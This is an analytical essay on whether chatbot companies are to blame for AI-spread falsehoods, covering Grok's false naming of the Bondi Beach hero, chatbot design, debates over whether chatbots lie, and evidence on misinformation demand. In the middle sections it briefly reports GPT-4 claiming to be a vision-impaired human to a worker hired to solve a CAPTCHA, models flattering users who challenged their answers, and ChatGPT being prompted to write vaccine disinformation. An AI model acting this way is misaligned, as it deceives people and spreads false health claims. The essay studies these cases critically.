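# Are chatbots released without ethical constraints responsible for the spread of falsehoods, and what governance would constrain them?

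## What the charge says and how chatbots are built and directed

An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken questions in fluent prose. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought the technology to a mass audience. Its rivals include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from vast amounts of text which words tend to follow which. Chatbots say many true things, but they state falsehoods in the same confident tone.

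Critics have blamed the companies for this almost from the start. Bailey and Schneider (2023), in *AI Shouldn't Decide What's True*, quoted the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who had just told the US Congress that such systems would create "persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before". An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *AI companies are reckless. Society will reap the consequences* (2025), accused companies of rushing chatbots out with little regard for how people would use them.

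In one sentence, the charge is that companies released chatbots without ethical constraints, and that the chatbots therefore spread falsehoods which people believe. An ethical constraint here means any deliberate design choice or instruction that limits what a chatbot will assert or help with. The sentence bundles together five claims, and each of them can be true or false:

1. A chatbot states a falsehood.
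2. People meet it.
3. They believe it.
4. They pass it on.
5. A missing constraint is the reason the chatbot stated it.

A chatbot might produce thousands of falsehoods that hardly anyone reads, or that its readers already believed. The claim about the missing constraint is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that the company left out a constraint that it could have imposed and that would have stopped the falsehood.

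### A false hero at Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach in Sydney. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them, and video of it spread worldwide. The same day, somebody registered a web address resembling that of a real Australian news outlet and published an article there crediting the act to "Edward Crabtree", a fictitious 43-year-old IT professional. According to *The Bondi Beach terror attack*, a fact-check by the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight, the photograph of the article's supposed reporter changed every time the page reloaded.

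The article was circulating on Musk's social network X by 9.46 that evening, according to Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025). It had been debunked by about 11 p.m., according to Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes*. By then an Australian television network had identified al Ahmed, and experts had exposed the site as a fake. X users can summon Grok into any thread by tagging it, and at 12.25 a.m. Grok still posted its first reply naming Crabtree as the hero. Over the next hour or so it gave several more people the false name. Its next answers did not commit to either man, and later ones described the Crabtree story as AI-generated fake news, but at 4 a.m. Grok was still occasionally presenting the story as fact.

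So the chatbot stated a falsehood, and people saw it because they had asked and the replies were public. It is less clear whether they believed it. Startup Daily describes a user who announced in a thread that the hero was really Crabtree, and only afterwards asked Grok who Crabtree was. That user wanted support for a claim they had already made. The article's author thought most of the exchanges followed this pattern and doubted that Grok's answers had spread far.

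Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online* found one X post carrying the name with more than 2,000 reposts, and AAP's *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* found Facebook users stating it as fact. Some of the posts included screenshots of the hoax article, which appeared more than two and a half hours before Grok repeated the name. The article probably did more than the chatbot to spread it.

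The case also illustrates four terms that the debate tends to blur. A falsehood is an untrue statement, whatever the intention behind it, so "Edward Crabtree disarmed the gunman" was a falsehood wherever it appeared. Whoever wrote the article presumably knew the claim was untrue, which makes it a lie, a falsehood stated with intent to deceive. The published article was disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread on purpose. A Facebook user who believed the story and shared it was spreading misinformation, the wider term for false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to deceive.

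That leaves the missing constraint. Judging it takes some knowledge of where in the making of a chatbot xAI could have put one.

### How a chatbot is made, and where a company can constrain it

Developers collect an enormous amount of text, most of it from the internet, and train the model to predict the next word. After each attempt, they adjust the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, explains that this often produces true statements because "The capital of France is Paris" appears far more often in the training text than the same sentence with Berlin. Where the text is sparse or wrong, the same procedure produces statements that only sound right, and there are mathematical reasons why a model guesses in these cases instead of stopping.

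A company can constrain a chatbot's training by choosing the text it learns from. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, observe that training data mix jokes, opinions and fiction with fact, and that nobody checks the data consistently. They think careful curation and annotation would make the results more reliable.

In the next stage, post-training, developers teach the model to behave as an assistant. In one common method, people compare alternative answers and the developers reward the model for producing the kind that people prefer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of researchers, notes that improvements in AI increasingly come from post-training techniques. A company can also use this stage to train in guardrails, the ethical constraints built into a released product, such as a refusal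 to help with a weapon or a readiness to answer "I don't know". But post-training can also work against these constraints. Wachter and colleagues cite evidence that human raters favour answers that sound assertive or match what they already believe, regardless of the facts, and a model trained on such ratings learns to give those answers.

Once the model is in a product, the company can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the chatbot receives before the user types anything. These might require it to cite sources, or give it a personality. Changing them takes no retraining, so the company can quickly add or drop a constraint. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI publicly promises never to use such instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. The promise matters because any company that runs a chatbot could do this.

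Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they look up web pages or documents and write the answer from them. Constraining these chatbots means deciding which sources to trust. Chatbots can also pass some questions to other software. In Fisher's example, ChatGPT passes a question about the distance between two cities to Wolfram Alpha, a program that calculates the answer from their coordinates.

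Filters, the last stage, are separate checks on the user's question or the draft answer. In the version Fisher describes, software compares the draft with existing online content before the user sees it, then removes or flags whatever does not fit.

When a user first asked Grok for the real name of the Bondi hero, it answered correctly. Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* reports that the answer changed after a second user gave it the contents of the hoax article. Grok therefore had the correct information but gave text from a site less than a day old at least as much weight as established news reports. A retrieval rule that discounted new web addresses, or a filter that checked names against several news organisations, might have prevented this.

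There is some evidence that xAI had applied few constraints of this sort. Hammond Pearce, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that Grok had much more limited content moderation than other AI systems, and pointed to instructions steering it towards "politically incorrect" claims and scepticism of mainstream media. An instruction to distrust mainstream media would have been unhelpful that night. But Pearce was discussing Grok in general and did not tie the Crabtree answers to any particular instruction. Pearce also said that no known technology guarantees the removal of false output. Other chatbots share the weakness, and *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025), an agency report in The Star, treats the episode as typical of how chatbots handle fast-moving news. When the magazine asked xAI for an explanation, it received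 what looked like an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". The claim that missing constraints were responsible in the Bondi case is therefore plausible but unproven.

### Whether a chatbot can lie

Headlines say that Grok lied. On the usual philosophical definition, a speaker lies only if they believe a statement is false and intend the hearer to accept it as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) adopts this definition for its tests of honesty in AI models. It is far from obvious that a chatbot has beliefs or intentions.

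"ChatGPT is bullshit", a 2024 paper by the University of Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, makes the best-known argument that chatbots do not lie. They take the word "bullshit" from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by someone indifferent to whether it is true. A student bluffing through an essay on an unread book is indifferent in this way, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it.

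They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it has no intention to convey truths. If it does have intentions, the best guide to them is what its makers designed it to do, which is to produce text that passes for human writing, with accuracy at most a by-product. They call the output of this indifference soft bullshit. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. They suggest that ChatGPT may produce this as well, since its function is to seem like a person with something to say, but they concede that this depends on contested views about minds.

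One objection is that rocks don't care about truth either, and nobody accuses them of bullshitting. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertion. Fisher finds this reply insufficient. She argues that if a model has no mind, it doesn't say anything, any more than the wind says "shhh" in the trees, so it cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says. She therefore defines bullshitting without mental terms, so that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without any step that assesses whether the answer is true.

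This makes bullshitting a contingent matter, because adding a step that checks would stop it. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event, but ChatGPT produced several paragraphs about a garden party in the summer of 1992 and a good-natured smile. A month later, its answer to the same question was that no record of such an incident existed. This is weak evidence of a lasting repair, and Fisher notes that other users went on getting false accounts. It does illustrate that a model's disposition to make things up depends on how its makers have set it up, which is a premise the case against the companies needs.

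Fisher's standard is low, though, because it requires neither a successful check nor good sources. If Grok took Crabtree's name from the hoax article instead of inventing it, it was arguably not bullshitting by that standard, but its answer was still wrong and left the people who asked no better off.

Whether chatbots can lie, in the strict sense, remains an open question. Bailey and Schneider recount the strongest candidate in the early literature, an experiment that OpenAI ran on its model GPT-4. GPT-4 had hired a worker online to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and claimed to be a human with a vision impairment. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) studies such behaviour systematically, mainly on a small open model from Meta. It defines hallucination as the model's chance of answering wrongly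 when asked directly, and lying as that chance when something in the situation gives the model a reason to deceive. The chance of lying is usually higher, because models follow instructions. But in many such tests the intent to deceive comes from the experimenter's prompt, and it is disputed whether that intent then belongs to the model.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) sets out two possible responses. Researchers can loosen the definition of lying so that it no longer requires a mind, or they can search inside the model for states that work like beliefs and intentions. *The MASK Benchmark* leans towards the second approach and holds that evidence for beliefs "in a meaningful sense" is mounting. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) is more doubtful about intentions, because today's chatbots seem to have the wrong goals and the wrong decision-making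 architecture for them. "Falsehood" is the accurate word for the Crabtree posts, since nothing in the record suggests that a model believed one name was true while trying to get people to believe the other.

Most chatbot falsehoods are called hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements that a model produces without being asked for a falsehood. Major's garden party is a clear example. Hicks, Humphries and Slater dislike the term because a model works the same way when it is wrong as when it is right, but the term remains in common use.

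Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. The garden party example shows some sycophancy too, because the question assumed there had been a fall and the answer accepted that assumption. According to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), American state attorneys general warned AI companies in December 2025 that sycophantic output may count as a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates its users, and so may expose the companies to liability.

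### How much constraint is "without"

No major chatbot is literally "released without ethical constraints." OpenAI's published rules include prohibitions that no user or developer can override, mostly on matters such as catastrophic risk and physical harm. Truthfulness and objectivity are lower-ranking defaults, which OpenAI describes as anchors for trust but which a user can switch off by explicit instruction. OpenAI also concedes that its released models do not yet fully follow the rules. Wachter and colleagues similarly argue that, across the industry, guardrails mostly keep chatbots away from sensitive or toxic subjects, and truthfulness is one performance measure among many, alongside helpfulness and profit.

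Products also differ. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested voice chatbots by prompting them to repeat false claims. ChatGPT and Gemini repeated some of the claims, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined to repeat any.

The complaint takes several forms. One is that a chatbot had no relevant constraint. Stanford Law School's *The Cardboard Cockpit and the Apprentice's Broom* describes Tessa, a chatbot that gave weight-loss tips to people with eating disorders, as "functioning, bereft of constraint".

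More often, critics mean that chatbots have too few constraints. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general made this complaint in a letter to thirteen companies, calling for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). The harms they cited were suicides and other deaths, and much of the anger about missing safeguards likewise has little to do with false news.

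Others object that chatbots have the wrong constraints. In 2023, Musk called OpenAI's chatbot too "politically correct" and proposed a "maximum truth-seeking" rival, which became Grok. Pearce criticizes Grok's instructions from the opposite direction, so the two complaints would call for opposite remedies.

The remaining form of the charge blames competition. The attorneys general allege that the race to be first may be endangering children, and the Stanford article accepts that a company that slows down to test may lose ground to its rivals. Both describe safeguards that companies skip before launch. A harsher version is that companies also remove existing safeguards because a competitor has fewer.

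## The case that the companies are to blame

Toby Walsh presents that harsher version in his 2023 essay *Chatbot revolution risks becoming a race of the reckless*. Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, had watched technology companies write ethical frameworks, hire scientists to apply them and resist calls for regulation. He argued that commercial pressure was now making the companies drop their caution.

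His accusation is one step in a longer argument, which critics usually make in pieces. Put together from Walsh, Gary Marcus and Pope Leo XIV, it runs as follows:

1. Chatbots often state falsehoods, in prose that gives readers no sign of which statements are wrong.
2. Chatbots also let anyone who wants to deceive produce convincing text at almost no cost.
3. Many people believe these falsehoods or pass them on.
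4. The companies knew about these dangers when they released their chatbots.
5. They could have waited, or imposed stronger constraints, but they were racing one another.
6. Those constraints would have prevented a large share of the falsehoods.
7. The companies are therefore to blame for that share.

Some critics, such as Bhardwaj (2026) in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, also demand legal consequences. Critics tend not to distinguish accidental falsehoods from deliberate ones. A student getting a wrong date from a chatbot is a different problem from a propagandist ordering a thousand fake articles, and a constraint that helps with one may do nothing about the other.

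### Competition and the early releases

The history usually starts with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and users soon had it posting racist messages and Holocaust denial, sometimes by telling it to repeat their words. Microsoft took it down within a day and apologized. Tay was a much simpler system than ChatGPT, and its failure had more to do with abuse than with factual error. But after Tay, no large company could plausibly claim surprise when users got a chatbot to produce something vile.

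Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, in mid-November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Marcus was among the researchers who immediately questioned its reliability. He writes in Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous* that Meta withdrew the model after three days, as reports spread that it could produce political and scientific misinformation. Meta had already made the model open-source and published a paper on how it worked, so anyone with the skills and money could build another.

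Google had kept its chatbot LaMDA from the public because of concerns about inaccuracy. After Microsoft announced that its search engine, Bing, would use ChatGPT, Google responded with Bard, which Walsh describes as LaMDA added to Google's search tool. Bard got a historical fact wrong in its marketing video, and the mistake cut about $100 billion from the market value of Google's parent company, as Axios' *Chatbots trigger next misinformation nightmare* reported at the time.

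The best evidence for Walsh's claim is that Google had identified the problem and chosen to wait, then stopped waiting when a rival moved. His evidence about the other companies is weaker. Microsoft let go of one of its AI ethics teams while adding ChatGPT to its software, and it ran GPT-4 inside Bing for months without telling anyone, although transparency was one of its stated principles. OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 without details of the training data, citing competition first and safety second. Such secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faults, but it does not show that either company left out a constraint that would have made its chatbot more accurate.

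Bing did have some constraints of that sort. According to Axios, Microsoft licensed NewsGuard's data on news sources and used it in the new Bing, and company officials said the chatbot would rely heavily on footnotes for fact-checking. Microsoft also argued that the only way to improve such an unfamiliar product was to have the public use it. That may be true, but it supports the critics on one point, since Microsoft presumably knew the chatbot had faults if it needed the public to find them.

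More recent accounts describe similar incentives. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), Tim Sanders, a software executive and a fellow at Harvard Business School, says that chatbots could tell users how confident the model is in an answer, but that their makers have no real incentive to add this. "Accuracy costs money," he says. "Being helpful drives adoption." Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) adds speed, user satisfaction and task completion to the goals that Wachter and colleagues saw alongside truthfulness. It also describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged answers they believed were wrong. The more they objected, the more the model responded with flattery and other forms of persuasion.

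Sanders was commenting from outside the AI companies, and neither article documents a company rejecting a fix because of its price. The 2025 article reports that companies were trying to reduce hallucinations, mainly by filling gaps in the training data. There is therefore good reason to think that companies weigh accuracy against other goals, but much less evidence of how often they put those goals first.

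### The falling cost of falsehood

Marcus's argument is mainly about the supply of misinformation. In an early version of his essay, which Communications of the ACM republished, he traced the threat to a combination of three facts: language models are unreliable, people can easily automate them to produce misinformation on an unprecedented scale, and they cost almost nothing to run.

As an example of unreliability, he reported that a chatbot asked why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk may reply that it helps to balance the milk's nutritional content. To illustrate deliberate falsehood, he described an experiment in which Shawn Oakley, an independent researcher, asked ChatGPT to write about vaccines "in the style of disinformation". ChatGPT invented a study, which it attributed to a leading American medical journal, and a statistic that the COVID-19 vaccine worked in only about 2 out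 of 100 people.

Marcus's essay compares the cost of Russian troll farms with that of a custom-trained language model. The troll farms spent more than $1 million a month during the 2016 US election, while at the end of 2022 a buyer could own such a model outright for less than $500,000. Marcus expected the price to keep falling. Errors wouldn't deter propagandists who don't mind if their articles contradict one another. Marcus cites a 2016 report by the research organization RAND on Russia's use of this approach, the "firehose of falsehood", which relies on volume and aims to leave people unsure what to trust.

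The comparison is rough, because it sets a running cost against a purchase price and because a troll farm also has to run accounts and find readers. A language model makes the writing cheaper, but whether it misleads more people depends on how much of the extra text reaches readers, which Marcus's figures do not show.

Marcus's evidence that chatbots had begun to spread falsehoods widely came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had posted so many of its answers that the site temporarily banned them, saying that too few were correct. The harm was real and widespread, but Marcus himself says that programmers are mostly not malicious, so the case illustrates the accidental spread of falsehoods better than the deliberate kind.

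Marcus wanted platforms to remove misleading machine-written content, governments to consider treating mass misinformation somewhat like libel, and stricter checks on who is behind an account. He did not ask OpenAI to add a guardrail to ChatGPT, but he did want a new kind of AI that would combine language models with databases and formal reasoning, because he held that existing chatbots had "literally no mechanisms for checking the truth" of their output. That is no longer accurate for chatbots that use retrieval, which can check their output against sources, although in the Bondi Beach case those sources included a hoax.

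### Truth as a common good

The fullest statement of the moral side of the argument is *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical, or formal letter of teaching from a pope. The Vatican released it on 25 May 2026 at a presentation where the Pope appeared with Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic (Newsday, 2026). Leo describes truth as "a common good and not the property of those with power". Establishing the facts takes verification, cross-checking of sources and responsible argument, which he thinks depend on trust between people. Anyone who damages that trust by deceiving one person therefore harms others too.

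Leo writes that disinformation did not begin with AI, but "today it finds a powerful amplifier in AI". He mentions the manipulation of content, images and videos, so the passage is closer to Marcus's worry about deliberate deception than to a complaint about hallucinations. He also argues that democracy weakens when people lose interest in what is true and settle for what seems useful, and that indifference to truth leads "slowly but surely" to totalitarianism. Hicks, Humphries and Slater attributed such indifference to chatbots, whereas Leo fears it in citizens. He offers this as a moral warning and gives no evidence of how far chatbots have made people more indifferent to truth.

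Leo rejects the defense, which a company might offer, that a chatbot is only a tool and its users decide what to do with it. He argues that every tool embodies choices about what to measure, ignore and optimize, so people should examine how a system is designed as well as how it is used. He wants responsibility to be clear at every stage, from the developers to those who rely on the system for decisions, and people must be able to identify who has to justify a decision and repair any harm. In his view, developers bear "a particular ethical and spiritual responsibility" because each design choice reflects a view of what human beings are.

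His view of competition is close to Walsh's. He calls for "disarming" AI, meaning freeing it from a race, driven by a desire for commercial or geopolitical dominance, for more powerful algorithms and larger datasets. He says that adopting AI more slowly can be "an exercise of responsible care" and does not mean opposing progress.

Other passages support the case against the companies less well. Leo observes that developers "cultivate" today's systems more than they build them, and that even the developers have a limited understanding of how they work. If so, a company could not easily have stopped its chatbot from producing falsehoods. He is also suspicious of constraints that companies choose by themselves. He argues that making AI more moral is not enough if a few people decide what counts as moral, and that truthful information "does not arise from centralized or automated control". He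 wants legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users and serious journalism, so a company would not have satisfied him just by giving its chatbot strict guardrails.

Leo had been more specific about chatbots four months earlier, in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (2026), his message for the Church's World Day of Social Communications. He wrote that systems which "present statistical probability as knowledge" offer approximations of the truth at best, and sometimes "outright delusions". He noted that only a handful of companies are behind these systems and asked the heads of online platforms not to let profit alone guide their strategies. But he also said that regulators should curb the spread of false content, news organizations should put accuracy before engagement, and users should check a chatbot's sources elsewhere.

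### The charge in late 2026

Marcus continues to make this charge. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), published on 24 October, he listed "wholesale disinformation" among the technology's harms, alongside phishing scams and deepfake pornography. The month before, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he had accused the leading companies of "knowingly and by their own admission" doing something irreversible and dangerous without public consent. However, the admissions he quoted were about AI that might one day kill everyone, a risk Marcus says he does not worry about too much. They do not show that anyone knew chatbots would spread falsehoods.

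On 28 September, the Pope criticized technology executives who want no guardrails on AI, but he was answering a question about catastrophe (The Straits Times, *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'*, 2026). *Defective products* (Kampmark, 2026) addresses the complaint about release more directly, arguing that companies should have advanced the technology cautiously, if they rolled it out at all.

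Organizations that test chatbots mostly make narrower claims. After journalists at public broadcasters in many countries graded chatbots' answers about the news, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union concluded in October 2025 that the failings were systemic and endangered public trust. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models repeated false claims both before and after its fact-checkers wrote about them. The later failures reflect worse on the companies because a correction was online by then. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) warns that deploying chatbots without public education and oversight risks amplifying misinformation.

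Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes Politico magazine, where two news researchers object that voters in the US midterm elections are "unknowingly" receiving partisan talking points from chatbots, presented as neutral summaries. A partisan talking point may be true, so their objection is to the chatbots' choice of sources rather than to falsehoods.

NewsGuard has worried most about deliberate misuse. In 2023 its co-founder Gordon Crovitz told Axios that the urgent issue was the number of malign actors, such as Russian or Chinese disinformation agents, who could use the new tools. NewsGuard also sells data that helps AI companies avoid false narratives, so it has a commercial interest in their concern. Yet Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that in NewsGuard's recent test with the American public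 broadcaster NPR, popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were better than search engines at not passing them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results fared worse. These results count against the idea that chatbots in general pass on propaganda. They are compatible with the idea that constraints matter, because products built on similar technology performed differently, but they cannot establish why.

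### What has to be true for the companies to be at fault

The companies are to blame only if they knew about the problem. Critics have a good case that they did, because Google had held LaMDA back over inaccuracy, and OpenAI's chief executive had acknowledged on Twitter that making the AI stick to the truth was a serious issue, as Marcus noted within weeks of ChatGPT's release. But the companies could have known that chatbots make mistakes without knowing that large numbers of people would believe them.

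Blaming the companies also requires that they could have acted differently, as Google did for a time. But once ChatGPT was out, a single company that waited would not have kept chatbots away from the public. The premise is therefore more convincing for the industry as a whole than for any one late entrant. Walsh concluded that governments would have to step in, as they do in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

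Finally, the constraints must have been capable of working, and this is the condition that the critics' own writings support least. Google was cautious in that it did not release LaMDA, but nothing in Walsh's essay suggests that Google knew how to fix the model's inaccuracy. Walsh expected the industry to solve hallucination "eventually". If Marcus was right that language models could not check facts and that the remedy was a new kind of AI, no guardrail available in 2022 would have made ChatGPT reliable. That would be a reason for OpenAI to have delayed the release, but it would not show that OpenAI left out a constraint that would have worked. The accusation about constraints is more plausible against the chatbots of 2026, which can search the web and decline to answer. It is also easier to test, because researchers can add a constraint to a chatbot and count the falsehoods that remain.

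## The case that the blame is misplaced, and the case against imposed constraints

Even if such a test showed that a constraint halved a chatbot's falsehoods, some researchers would expect the public to remain about as misinformed as before, because they think chatbots add little to the falsehoods already in circulation. Free-speech advocates, by contrast, think chatbots matter a great deal, so they worry about anyone having the power to decide what a chatbot may treat as true.

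### Demand, attention and the supply of falsehood

Marcus argues that falsehoods have become cheap to make, so there will be more of them. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) call this fear overblown, along with the fears that AI will make misinformation more convincing and that it will tailor misinformation to each reader.

They argue that a larger supply of misinformation spreads further only if people want more than they can find, or if its producers cannot keep up. They see no sign of either. Misinformation is already free and plentiful, and most of it goes unnoticed. The average internet user consumes very little, while a small, very active group consumes most of it. Members of that group have the same access as everyone else, but they tend to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online worldwide, yet they are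 more popular in more corrupt countries. Because people have limited attention, a new false article mostly competes with old ones for the same readers.

On quality, they reply that propagandists could already make their material look more professional, with Photoshop for example, but may choose not to because polish can make a post seem less authentic. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would rarely see the improved fakes. They estimate that, because journalists can use AI too, it would tip the balance towards misinformation only if it increased the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable news.

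That figure follows from how rare misinformation is. If somebody reads 100 reliable articles for every false one, a 1% rise in reliable reading adds as many articles as a doubling of false reading. The arithmetic is correct, but it measures the balance between true and false reading rather than harm, and an extra accurate article about football does not undo any harm done by an extra false one about vaccines.

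Simon, Altay and Mercier doubt that AI's ability to write a different message for each voter will have much effect, because it still costs money to put the message in front of that voter and tailored political advertising has small effects at best. They also said that language models held no direct information about their users. This is the paper's most outdated point, since people now tell chatbots a good deal about themselves. They admit that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that the harm could be greater elsewhere.

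If demand for falsehoods is what matters, the people who stir it up and the platforms that serve it deserve more of the blame. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) concluded that politicians' willingness to lie and break other norms had mattered much more than AI in the 2024 elections. Two of the biggest falsehoods of that year's American campaign were the claim that immigrants were eating pets and invented stories about the government mishandling hurricane relief. The security expert Bruce Schneier said in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* that AI drove the spread of neither. The Integrity Institute's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, written by a practitioner who had worked on election safeguards at large technology companies, argues that new AI tools mostly help people do old kinds of harm on platforms that never fixed their known weaknesses.

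The first of two good replies is that making text easier to produce can sometimes help a operation get it distributed. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles, and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them, so the operatives did not need to build their own audience, though how many people read the stories is unknown.

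The other reply is that the argument from limited attention depends on the reader being human. A chatbot with web search can draw on an article that almost nobody has visited and repeat it to someone who would never have looked for it. Huo reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has increased its output as propagandists use AI to write more. Simon and Altay accept that AI-generated content could have more effect in a data void, a subject on which few reliable pages exist, so that unreliable ones fill the search results. But the chatbots in Huo's test mostly debunked such propaganda, so more articles do not necessarily lead to more false answers.

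### The deepfakes of 2024 and 2026

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, tested the supply argument against actual cases. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they examined every instance of AI use that WIRED had collected from that year's elections worldwide. In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. For instance, a candidate with laryngitis used a cloned voice to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI avatars to avoid government retribution.

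For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making a similar fake without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or by taking footage out of context, seven times as often as AI-generated content in its collection of misinformation about the US election.

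Their explanation is that successful misinformation is aimed at people who already agree with it. Such people are not very sceptical and may knowingly pass on something false, so a crude fake is enough. Schneier agrees in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* and adds that people share misinformation as social signalling.

The review has limits, some of which Kapoor and Narayanan point out. WIRED's list may have gaps, and it could not include deceptions that nobody detected. They also sorted the cases by intent, so a chatbot's wrong answer to a sincere question counts as non-deceptive, though they say such answers are not benign. We can therefore learn little from the finding that half the uses were not deceptive about hallucination, which is a large part of the charge against the chatbot companies.

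*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the mild record, and calls accounts based on cost, quality and distribution "technologically determinist". It finds that influencers, political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious to limit legal and reputational risks. The fake phone message in which President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote fits this account. According to PolitiFact, the magician who made the audio needed 20 minutes and $1, while the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. If fear of such penalties holds people back, the small number of deceptive deepfakes is partly a success for legal constraints on people, rather than for guardrails in chatbots.

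The 2026 US midterms were a much larger trial. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). One ad used a deepfake video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for a Texas Senate seat (Reuters, 2026, *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*). Talarico won despite being among the most deepfaked candidates of the year. Republicans lost heavily up and down the ballot (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

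Simon and Altay would have predicted this, since they cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how Americans voted in general elections. But the election result is a crude measure of belief, because voters may have believed a false clip and voted for Talarico anyway. In a poll reported in *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026), a large minority said the fakes had fooled them at least once. The poll counts only people who later found out, or think they did, so it misses anyone who is still fooled.

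Fakes could also do harm by making people doubt genuine footage, a fear experts express in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026). Simon and Altay think general scepticism could rise, but they expect people to turn to sources they already trust, and by mid-2025 they had found little evidence of widespread doubt.

### When the chatbot itself is wrong

Deepfake ads are a poor guide to what happens when a chatbot gives a false answer to an honest question. Simon, Altay and Mercier set this problem aside in 2023. They accepted that chatbots would probably mislead people with little internet experience, but saw no clear way for an honest user's error to spread and become a significant risk to society.

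In 2025, Simon and Altay gave three reasons for calm about the problem. People hear false statements from friends and colleagues all the time without dramatically changing their political views. Companies can design chatbots to reduce the risk, for example by linking to sources or declining certain topics, and some already do. People also get information elsewhere, so one answer is unlikely to settle their opinion.

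The comparison with friends is the weakest of these. One friend's mistake reaches a few people, and other friends make different mistakes. More than a billion people now use chatbots, many of them built on the same few models, so a single error can recur in thousands of conversations. Simon and Altay also note that the harm could be larger if chatbots take time away from more trustworthy sources, though they suspect chatbots are on average more accurate than some of the sources people use now.

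Their point about design supports the critics. If chatbot errors do little harm partly because companies have built in guardrails, then a company that leaves them out bears some responsibility for the harm that results. Kapoor and Narayanan note that Google and OpenAI restricted their chatbots from answering election questions late in the 2024 US campaign, so the limited harm seen that year does not show what unconstrained chatbots would have done.

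Few people may be exposed to chatbots' falsehoods, at least about elections. In a Pew survey cited by Bode and Groome (2026) in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Errors could still matter to those who did. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* reports that before Scotland's election in May 2026, researchers found that chatbots answered 34% of election questions incorrectly, sometimes confusing candidates. A wrong answer about how to vote can do damage without changing anyone's politics, so evidence that people are hard to persuade gives little reassurance about such errors.

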